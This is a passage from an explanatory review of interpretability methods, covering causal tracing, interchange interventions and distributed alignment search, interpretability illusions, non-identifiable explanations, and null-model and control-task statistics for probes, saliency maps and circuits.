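ROME edited the middle layers because causal tracing suggested that facts were stored there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether tracing predicts the best layer to edit for each fact. They took 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, traced each one, and used ROME to replace it at several layers. Many facts seemed to be stored outside the layers that researchers usually edit, but editing the usual layers still worked.

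They then calculated how much of the variation in editing success they could predict. The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of it on its own, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME edits this model by default, stronger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits, with a correlation of −0.13.

ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In those experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing was most useful when the task was to make the model produce the right fact from a noisy subject, which is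 almost the same setup as causal tracing.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. An edit to one layer can then override what another layer contributes. This doesn't refute causal tracing as a way to find where information flows during a run, but it means that successfully editing a fact at one layer doesn't confirm that the fact was stored there. Their experiments covered short English prompts and two fairly small models.

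*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) strengthened the evidence for this problem. Wang and Veitch began with an earlier method that uses probes to pick 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads and shifts their activations to make its answers more truthful. With simple shifts, the chosen heads worked much better than random ones, which suggested that truthfulness was located there. But when Wang and Veitch used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random sets often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five of these edits each made the model about as truthful as training across all its attention layers did, and none of the five heads had stood out in the probe's results.

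The chosen heads had done better earlier because the editing method was weak. But an optimised edit can add signals that the model would never produce by itself, whereas activation patching inserts values from another real run. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using edits to confirm a location than against using patching to do so.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues more generally that when several pathways are each sufficient for a behaviour, causal experiments can support several incompatible explanations of it, and more data of the same kind won't distinguish between them. It recommends asking richer questions of a network, usually with more targeted interventions. The backup name movers are a good example, since they are nearly invisible until someone removes the regular name movers.

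Researchers also changed which components they patch. In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues used learned features to trace how a production model gets from "Dallas" to "Austin", and others built circuits from individual neurons. Li and Subramani built circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and these were hardly specific to their tasks, which suggests that whole heads are coarse units. Wang and colleagues had compared their circuit with a smaller one for the same task, but not with circuits for other tasks.

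The indirect object circuit has become a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the task to study why GPT-2 small gets some prompts wrong, partly because researchers could compare new findings with the known circuit. But the circuit's fame makes it a poor test for AI agents that do interpretability research, because an agent that appears to rediscover it may only be remembering it. In one answer in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 described the name movers and S-inhibition heads by referring to published work, which it wrongly credited to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research.

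## Causal inference: testing whether a network carries out an algorithm

### When a simple model can stand in for a detailed one

Suppose a network takes three digits, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. It might add a and b first, add b and c first, or add all three in one step. Activation patching can find the parts of the network that affect the answer, but it doesn't by itself establish which of these procedures the network follows. To test that, researchers borrowed causal abstraction, the part of causal theory that studies when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a detailed one.

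Scientists often summarise many small-scale variables with a single large-scale one. Temperature summarises the motion of molecules, and it works well as a cause because heating a gas in a sealed container raises the pressure however the individual molecules move. Total cholesterol works less well because it combines LDL, which raises the risk of heart disease, with HDL, which does not, so the effect of raising it depends on which one rises.

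According to *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024), the formal theory began with work by Rubenstein and colleagues on exact transformations between causal models. In 2019 Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern defined a stricter relation, constructive abstraction, in which each variable of the simple model corresponds to its own separate group of variables in the detailed one. The relation holds if, for every input x and every intervention i with a counterpart in the simple model,

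τ(Nᵢ(x)) = A_τ(i)(τ(x)).

Here N is the detailed model, A is the simple one, and τ translates from N to A. Intervening on N and then translating must give the same result as translating first and then intervening on A.

In the original theory, both models and the translation are given, and one only has to check whether the equation holds. Interpretability researchers know the detailed model completely, since it is the network, but they have to guess the algorithm A and search for the translation τ. Most of the later objections concern that search.

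### Swapping the first sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, turned the definition into an experiment, which they illustrated with a network that adds three digits. They first propose an algorithm, such as

s = a + b, output = s + c.

They then choose a location L in the network that might hold s. To test the choice, they run the network on a base input but replace the activation at L with the one from a run on a different source input. They call this an interchange intervention. If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the algorithm predicts an output of 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

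One swap is not enough. Each digit in this source is larger by 3 than the one in the base, so a network that held b + c at L would also output 12. The source (4, 7, 9) separates the possibilities:

| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |
| b | 11 |
| a + b | 14 |
| a + c | 15 |
| b + c | 17 |
| The total | 20 |

Three digits from 0 to 9 give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs. A proof requires that the prediction hold for every pair and that the location that holds c pass the same test. In larger problems, researchers test a sample of the pairs.

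Unlike in ordinary activation patching, the researcher predicts a specific output before every swap. The test is also stricter than a linear probe, which can detect the sum even if no later layer uses it. In that case, the swap would leave the output at 6.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to networks that classify the logical relation between two sentences containing words like "every", "no" and "not". A BERT model got 88% of a hard test set right and partly matched an algorithm that combines the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46% right and did not match the algorithm.

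Since perfect matches are rare, researchers usually report the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's output) / (all swaps tested).

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this score to measure how closely an approximate abstraction holds. What counts as a high score depends on the task. If a task has only two possible outputs, for example, guessing gives about 50%.

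Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead swaps activations in ways that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is right. If L holds only a + b, we can replace its activation for (1, 2, 3) with the one for (0, 3, 8), because a + b is 3 in both cases, and the output should stay at 6. Researchers also replace activations in the parts that the hypothesis calls irrelevant with activations from random inputs, so that a hypothesis fails if it relies on a location the network never uses. The score is the share of the network's performance that remains after these swaps.

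### Distributed alignment search

Early interchange interventions swapped whole neurons, but a network can spread one value over neurons that also carry others. Suppose a layer of two neurons mixes s = a + b with c:

h₁ = 0.8s − 0.6c, h₂ = 0.6s + 0.8c.

The network outputs 0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which equals s + c. The base (1, 2, 3) produces the activations (0.6, 4.2), and the source (4, 7, 9) produces (3.4, 13.8). Replacing the base's first activation with the source's gives an output of 6.56, and replacing only the second gives 19.44. Neither output matches the predicted 14, even though the network does use the first sum.

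The direction v = (0.8, 0.6) carries s alone. We can therefore swap only the part of the activation along v:

h′ = h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)v.

This changes the activations from (0.6, 4.2) to (7, 9), and the output is 14.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu et al., 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to find such directions. DAS trains only a rotation of the layer's axes, leaving the network and the algorithm unchanged. At each training step, it makes swaps along some of the rotated axes, compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's predictions, and adjusts the rotation to improve the match.

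One test of DAS used a small network that takes two pairs of objects and answers yes if both pairs match or neither does. A natural algorithm for this task checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the first layer, DAS found an alignment with this algorithm that had 100% IIA, while alignments with whole neurons reached at most 73%. An algorithm that only stores the first object scored about 50%, no better than chance, so DAS did not confirm every hypothesis. But these scores are the best of three runs, measured on the data used for fitting.

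If L held a and b as two separate numbers, swapping both would still give 14, even though the network had not yet added them. To rule this out, Geiger and colleagues searched inside each aligned subspace for a part that held just one of the inputs. In the matching network, the search did no better than chance, which suggests that the network had computed whether the objects were equal. In a BERT model that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", the search succeeded with an IIA of 97–98%, so the model had stored the two words separately.

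### A pathway that opens only during patching

A swap can produce the predicted output without using the network's normal mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed this with a tiny network that is easy to adapt to the adding example. Suppose three neurons hold (s, 0, s), and the output is

0·h₁ + 2h₂ + h₃ + c.

The third neuron carries the sum, the first has no effect on the output, and the second is always 0. Suppose we swap along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which ignores the third neuron. With s = 3 in the base and s = 11 in the source, the activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (7, 4, 3), and the output is 2 × 4 + 3 + 3 = 14, as the algorithm predicts. The first neuron differs by 8 between the two inputs, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second neuron, which activates a dormant pathway that the network never uses by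 itself.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with the right name. They used DAS to look for a signal encoding which name came first, both in the layer-8 MLP, which has no known role in the circuit, and in the residual stream. Then they removed the part of each direction that the weights that follow it map to zero, and patched again.

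| Patch | Drop in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A drop above 100% means that the model now prefers the wrong name on average. The comparison with the whole MLP is the most persuasive, because if the layer carried the signal, replacing all its activations should have worked at least as well as replacing them along one direction. The layer might instead contain two signals that normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues think this unlikely, because their argument implies that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. Misleading directions are easy to find because at least 2,304 of the 3,072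 dimensions of the MLP's activations have no effect on its output.

The same mechanism may explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. An edit can activate a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact.

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind DAS, objects that removing the disconnected part also makes good directions look bad. In the tiny network, doing this to the third neuron, which carries the sum, leaves only 20% of the effect, so the swap in the adding example would give 7.6 instead of 14. These figures depend on leaving the shortened direction as it is. Stretching it back to length 1 restores the full effect, but it does the same for the misleading direction. Either way, the test doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network.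 Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the axes of their tiny network makes the good and bad directions change places, so their argument has to rest on GPT-2.

For GPT-2, the two groups have nearly the same measurements. Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. Since the model completes the task correctly more than 90% of the time, they read 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components may share a signal, and one of them can matter without changing an answer by itself. Wu and colleagues reply that, on that measure, a fall in the model's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a drop of about 50%. Neither group believes that the MLP holds the name signal, so the dispute is mostly about whether "illusion" is the right word. But a researcher who had seen only the 46.7%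 might have believed that the MLP holds the signal, which is a good reason to report the IIA and the whole-component patch as well.

### Maps that can fit any algorithm

DAS only rotates the axes, so its map between the network and the algorithm is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. A researcher could apply any invertible map to the activations, swap some of the resulting numbers and undo the map. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with any network that solves it, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, and that every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.

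The adding network shows roughly why. If each triple of digits has its own activation, a complicated enough map can assign the pair (a + b, c) to that activation, whatever the network does with the digits. Swapping in 11 for the first number turns (3, 3) into (11, 3), and the inverse map sends (11, 3) to some activation that makes the network output 14. A different map could equally use (b + c, a). Both orders of addition would score 100% because the maps would be doing the first addition instead of the network.

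The theorem shows only that such maps exist, and it assumes the network solves the task. In separate experiments, Sutter and colleagues trained nonlinear maps on networks that didn't solve it. An untrained network reached an IIA of more than 80% on the task with two pairs of objects. Untrained language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters reached 100% on the name task when aligned with an algorithm that first works out the order of the names. The two smallest models never learned the task after full training, but the maps could still align them with the algorithm.

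Nonlinear maps also undermined conclusions about where in the network a computation happens. With linear maps, the IIA for the matching algorithm fell sharply by the third layer, which suggested that the network used the comparisons earlier. With nonlinear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer. The one exception to the general pattern was the algorithm that stores the first object. Its IIA stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to maps that were too small. So the maps they trained could not fit everything the theorem allows.

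### Counting the rival explanations

Several explanations can fit the same network even without powerful maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An algorithm for XOR can compute "at least one" and "not both", then check that both are true. Another can compute "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", then check whether either is true. These algorithms always give the same answer but have different intermediate values.

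The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each. Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect alignments with the network, including some for each algorithm. They also started from the network, deleted every possible combination of its parts, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be consistently read as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, which gives more than 45,000 explanations of the network.

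These totals count the same algorithm in different neurons as separate explanations, so they overstate how many different algorithms fit. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so few cases could rule an explanation out. But when Méloux and colleagues widened the layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but using more than four gates did not reduce them significantly further. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

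Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model. Its tasks are far richer than a small network's, which might rule out many competing explanations, but it also has far more components in which to find them. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to show why.

### What the proposed remedies can rule out

None of the proposed remedies has become standard. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the field's standards as still evolving.

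The simplest remedy is to allow only linear maps. Sutter and colleagues followed a language model through training and found that the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the name task, while an eight-layer nonlinear map scored nearly 100% from the start of training. But a linear map will miss a value that the network stores along a curve, and linearity doesn't solve the other problems. The misleading direction in GPT-2 was linear, and the rival explanations of XOR needed no rotation. Geiger and colleagues found in 2023 that DAS could score above chance on an untrained network if its hidden layer was large enough.

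Another remedy is to test the map on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on some names, and it failed when they tested it on others. This is strong evidence that the map had learned facts about particular names instead of the model's mechanism. The choice of test matters, though, because maps of this kind had passed on new sentences with familiar names. Wu and colleagues made a related criticism of Makelov and colleagues' factual recall experiment, which fitted a direction to one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair.

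Even with both remedies, two incompatible algorithms can each reach 100% IIA on a network that follows neither. Suppose one layer of a network holds the digits a, b and c in separate neurons, and the next layer adds all three in one step. With the inputs from before, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 14, as "a + b first" predicts, and a swap along (0, 1, 1)/√2 gives 17, as "b + c first" predicts. Both maps are linear, and both predictions hold for every pair of inputs, including new ones.

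A perfect score for one algorithm is much better evidence when a rival fails at the same location, though researchers can test only the rivals they think of. In the two-neuron layer that held only a + b and c, no map could make "b + c first" succeed on every pair, because the layer did not distinguish (1, 2, 3) from (2, 1, 3), which have different values of b + c. Geiger and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they tested an algorithm that stored only the first object.

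Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't identify a single one either, because the two orders of addition are equally simple. Méloux and colleagues could not single out one explanation by sparsity in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two sufficient pathways, in which the two smallest explanations are mirror images and so equally simple.

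In that example, interventions on single components identify the right explanation. They also do so for the one-step adder, where swapping only the neuron that represents a changes the output from 6 to 9, which shows that the network has not yet combined a with b. If at least one candidate explanation is exactly right, adding tests can only reduce the number of candidates that fit perfectly. Choosing the tests is difficult because each one takes more runs of the network, and when a backup pathway operates only in some contexts, nobody knows in advance which intervention will expose it.

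Researchers can also build the algorithm into a network during training. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains a network with interchange interventions so that it learns to respond as a chosen algorithm does. Researchers then don't have to guess where the first sum is, but because this method produces a new network, they can't use it to explain one that already exists.

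If several explanations fit the evidence, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them. How much the differences between them matter depends on the purpose. Either order of addition is enough to predict the adder's output, but finding out whether the network ever computes a + b requires evidence that rules out the other order and the one-step sum.

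## Statistics: control tasks, random networks and error estimates

### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009 the neuroscientist Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recounts that a standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional situations. The analysis had separately tested each of the many small cubes, called voxels, that a scan divides the brain into, without correcting for the number of tests.

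Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this strong when there is no real effect, so each test of a nonexistent effect has a 5% chance of producing a false finding. Suppose a researcher checks whether 50 directions in each of a network's 12 layers correlate with the tone of film reviews, and none of them really does. That makes 600 tests, and on average

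600 × 0.05 = 30

of them will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false finding at all is 0.95⁶⁰⁰, or less than one in 20 trillion.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05/600, or about 0.00008. The chance of any false finding is then at most 5%, but the researcher will miss many real but weak effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false findings among the reported results. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (rank/600), and accepts that result and all those before it. For example, the tenth smallest p-value passes if it is below about 0.0008.

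The salmon study contributed to a wider re-examination of methods in brain imaging. Other researchers showed that some studies had exaggerated their correlations by analysing data that were not independent, and that widely used statistical procedures produced too many false positives. In 2020 a large comparison found that groups given the same data and question reached different results. Psychologists faced a similar crisis and responded with larger samples, explicit corrections and preregistration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results.

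Interpretability researchers can run their own version of the dead-fish test by repeating the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. This copy is a null model, a system known to lack the mechanism being studied. If a method still finds the mechanism there, it has failed a basic check.

### Saliency maps that ignore the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested saliency maps against null models in two ways. First, they randomised a trained classifier's weights layer by layer, starting at the output, and redrew the map at each stage. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than guessing on new images. If a map of a medical scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned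 diagnoses, the map could not explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

The plain derivatives that Simonyan and colleagues plotted in 2013 passed both tests because the maps changed a great deal. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative derivatives to zero at every ReLU on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however many layers the researchers randomised.

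Some other methods multiply each derivative by the brightness of its pixel, or do something close to it. Their maps still looked like the original photograph after randomisation, although the signs were scrambled. For example, suppose three pixels have the values (0, 0, 5), and the trained network's derivatives are (2, −1, 3). The map is (0, 0, 15). With random derivatives of (−1, 4, −2), it is (0, 0, −10). A plot of only the size of each value highlights the third pixel both times, because the other two pixels are zero in the picture and stay zero whatever the derivatives are.

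Adebayo and colleagues also found that an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network, produced pictures strikingly similar to some saliency maps. They explained the resemblance with a single convolutional layer, in which the derivative at a pixel depends only on which nearby neurons are active. The same pattern of neurons is active everywhere across a plain wall, so the map is flat there, but both the pattern and the map change at the wall's edge, even if the weights are random.

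*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods on images and found that every method that leaves the derivatives unmodified responded to randomised weights. But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome depends on the images. The researchers made pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided backpropagation now passed the check, because it highlighted whichever object determined the label. So it does depend on the weights when a picture contains several objects it could highlight. The original warning still applies to a photograph of a single bird, where an outline of the bird looks like a good explanation whether or not the network has learned anything.

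Passing both tests is also weak evidence by itself. A program that turned a network's weights into meaningless noise would pass, since different weights would give different noise.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a task a probe can learn on its own. They studied ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech using 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might always count as an adverb and "ran" as a number. Nothing about English grammar helps with this task. A probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

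selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are the results for ELMo's first layer, in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large probe was 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one but could memorise almost any tags, so its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. On the harder task of finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, a probe of this kind did slightly better on the control version than on the real one. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 neurons helped and barely reduced accuracy, whereas dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably help.

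Selectivity also revealed a difference between trained and untrained networks that accuracy barely showed. A linear probe for parts of speech reached 96.6% accuracy on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on a version whose layers had random weights. But its accuracy on the random tags was 65% with the trained layer and 76% with the untrained one. Hewitt and Liang concluded that individual words were easier to recognise in the untrained network, and that a probe there could do well by memorising each word's usual tag. In the trained layer, the probe had to rely more on something else, presumably grammar.

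A high score on a control task may partly reflect the model as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts a language model. The probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones, which made it the least selective in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a control task. A random tag is still a property of the word, and the activations do identify the word. For a related reason, Barez and colleagues take low selectivity to mean that we can't tell whether the probe has used the intended property, not that the property is absent.

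Later researchers design control tasks to test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict when patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning would succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting each activation's position. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among activations from the same position. All 50 probes in the main results still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

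### Sparse autoencoders on untrained transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues applied the randomisation test to sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on five versions of each:

- the ordinary trained model
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers of the same average and spread
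- the same, but with the trained numbers that represent each token left in place
- the model as it was before its first training step
- the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each token, so that "dog" never looked the same twice

For each autoencoder, a language model described 100 entries and then used its descriptions to judge which words in new texts had activated them. On the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, and only the version fed with noise scored at about the level of guessing. The gap was wider for small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that these scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Reconstruction scores for the trained and randomised versions were often similar too. Korznikov and colleagues found much the same when they randomised parts of the autoencoder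 instead of the language model.

The entries themselves were less alike than their scores. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each entry's activity was spread over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σₜ pₜ log pₜ,

where pₜ is the share of the entry's activity that falls on token t. With logarithms to base 2, an entry that responds only to "dog" scores 0, and one that responds equally to four tokens scores 2. In the trained models the entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract things. In the randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. A description such as "the word 'dog'" is easy to write and easy to verify, so an autoencoder full of such entries can earn a high score for interpretability without revealing anything the network has learned.

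### A random BERT and four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, first released in December 2025 and later revised, brings these cases together. The researchers repeated the salmon experiment with BERT. They gave a version with random weights 300 sentences from film reviews, averaged its activations over each sentence, and tested whether the main directions of variation in each layer correlated with the review being positive or negative. They deliberately applied no correction, and several directions were significant. A simple probe also predicted the sentiment of unseen reviews better than chance.

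A correction for multiple comparisons would probably remove the correlations, which were individually weak, but it would not remove the probe's success, because the probe was detecting a real difference between the activations. Random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them, so a review containing "wonderful" still produces different activations from one containing "awful". The probe's success therefore doesn't show that the network had learned about sentiment.

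*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore separates four types of failure:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | The result depends on the sample, the random seed or the settings, or nobody corrected for the number of tests | 30 false findings in 600 tests |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | A single direction for a quantity that the network stores along a curve |
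| Non-identifiability | Several incompatible explanations fit equally well | Two orders of addition for the same adding network |
| Mismatch with the claim | The researcher measures one thing and claims another | A probe can read sentiment, so the network must compute it |

Standard statistical methods can handle estimation error, and null models expose much of the mismatch between measurements and claims. Researchers can reveal misspecification by reporting the error that remains after the best fit. The paper treats non-identifiability as the deepest of the four problems because a larger sample doesn't resolve it. The salmon study didn't have this problem, since a statistical correction was enough to remove the apparent brain activity.

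### What an untrained network still contains

The probe's success on a random BERT suggests an objection to using random networks as controls. An untrained network receives the entire text and passes much of it on, whereas a dead salmon takes in nothing from a photograph. Heap and colleagues suggest that something similar may explain their own results, since language is already sparse and random layers may preserve or even amplify that structure. The autoencoder would then be describing the random network correctly. Adebayo and colleagues likewise note that an explanation that ignores the weights might still be useful for understanding a network's architecture.

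Matching a random network doesn't make a finding false, as the objection says. Whether the comparison is fair depends on the claim. A researcher who claims only that a layer's activations contain a property doesn't need to get a better result than a random network would give. But most researchers who publish a probe or a dictionary want to say what a model has learned, and to support that they need to show that the property is clearer in the trained network than in an untrained one.

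To measure that difference, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same method on many random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random versions).

With 100 random versions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty versions are enough for a p-value below 0.05. The researchers tried this on three probing tasks.

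The first task was sentiment again, now with 1,000 sentences. Probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing. No layer did significantly better than the 100 random versions, though the later layers came closer. The second task was parts of speech, where only the middle layers beat the random versions. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes directly from the identity of each word.

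The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Other researchers had used this task to argue that language models learn a map of the world. The null models for Pythia-160M kept the trained numbers for each token and randomised only the layers that process them. Those starting numbers alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates, and about 38% after passing through the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and clearly better by the end of the model. So the trained layers do add to the model's map, but a comparison with guessing would have credited them with much that was already in the starting numbers.

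Keeping part of the network intact in this way gives a graded set of null models, each suited to a different question:

| Null model | What a better score in the trained network suggests |
|---|---|
| All weights random | Training made a difference somewhere |
| Only the token representations kept | The layers add something to the words themselves |
| One block of layers randomised | The finding depends on that block |
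| Activations rotated at random | The finding depends on particular neurons or directions |
| A partly trained version | The property developed late in training |
| Shuffled labels | The method can't fit just any set of labels |

The choice matters because a null model that suits one claim can be useless for another. Rotating the activations preserves all the distances between them, so an ordinary linear probe would do equally well before and after. But rotation is a good test of claims about individual neurons because it mixes them together. Several of these null models also take little compute because they don't require retraining the language model.

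Researchers with more freedom to choose a null model can also get the result they want by picking one that is easy to beat. The paper asks them to report which one they used and why. Even a demanding null model only rules out the alternatives it represents. A comparison with random networks would have shown the problem with the flexible maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match untrained language models to an algorithm. But a trained network can beat every random version and still fit two incompatible explanations.

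### Testing circuits against random circuits

For a circuit, the natural comparison is with other parts of the same network. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual claims about circuits into formal tests. They describe a circuit as a set of edges, the connections between attention heads and layers of neurons, and began with three strict requirements:

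1. **Equivalence.** The circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half the examples. The researchers allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
2. **Independence.** Once the circuit is gone, the scores of what remains should have no statistical relation to the full model's scores.
3. **Minimality.** Removing any edge should matter. To decide what counts as mattering, they added random paths to the circuit, removed an edge from each, and used these presumably useless edges as the standard.

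They tested six circuits. Two came from small transformers that a program had built to carry out a known algorithm. Two came from toy models, one for continuing a repeated sequence ("induction") and one for completing the documentation of a computer program ("docstring"). The other two, both from GPT-2 small, were the indirect object circuit and a circuit for sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19", where the next number should be above 73.

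| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The built-in circuits show that a correct explanation can pass the tests. For the two GPT-2 circuits, the most informative failure is on minimality. About 20% of the edges in the indirect object circuit and about half of those in the greater-than circuit could be removed without making the circuit less faithful.

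A pass is harder to interpret for the equivalence and independence tests. Both treat the circuit as good unless there is enough evidence against it, so a bad circuit can pass if there are too few examples. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much, so a circuit that scored far above the model on half the examples and far below it on the rest would pass.

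Two more lenient tests compared each circuit with 100 random ones. The GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than most random circuits containing up to 90% of the model's edges, so chance did not explain their faithfulness. Removing any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than removing an equally large random set of edges from the rest of the model. Li and Subramani later found this kind of control too easy, since removing another task's circuit could do nearly as much damage as removing the right one.

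In the removal test, oddly, replacing every edge in the model with its value from a similar prompt did less damage than replacing only the circuit's edges. This happened for both GPT-2 circuits, but not when the edges were set to zero instead. Shi and colleagues concluded that a circuit cannot be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

### How much discovered circuits vary

All these tests take one circuit as given, but a researcher who repeated the search might find a different one. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe the search as an estimate from a sample. Patching an edge gives an effect for one pair of prompts. The researcher wants the average effect over all prompts of that kind, but has an average over only a few hundred or thousand, and keeps the edges with the largest averages. If two edges average 0.50 and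 0.49 and the cut-off falls between them, a slightly different sample can swap them, so small errors in the averages can change which edges the circuit includes.

A common measure of agreement between two circuits is the Jaccard index,

J = (edges in both circuits) / (edges in at least one).

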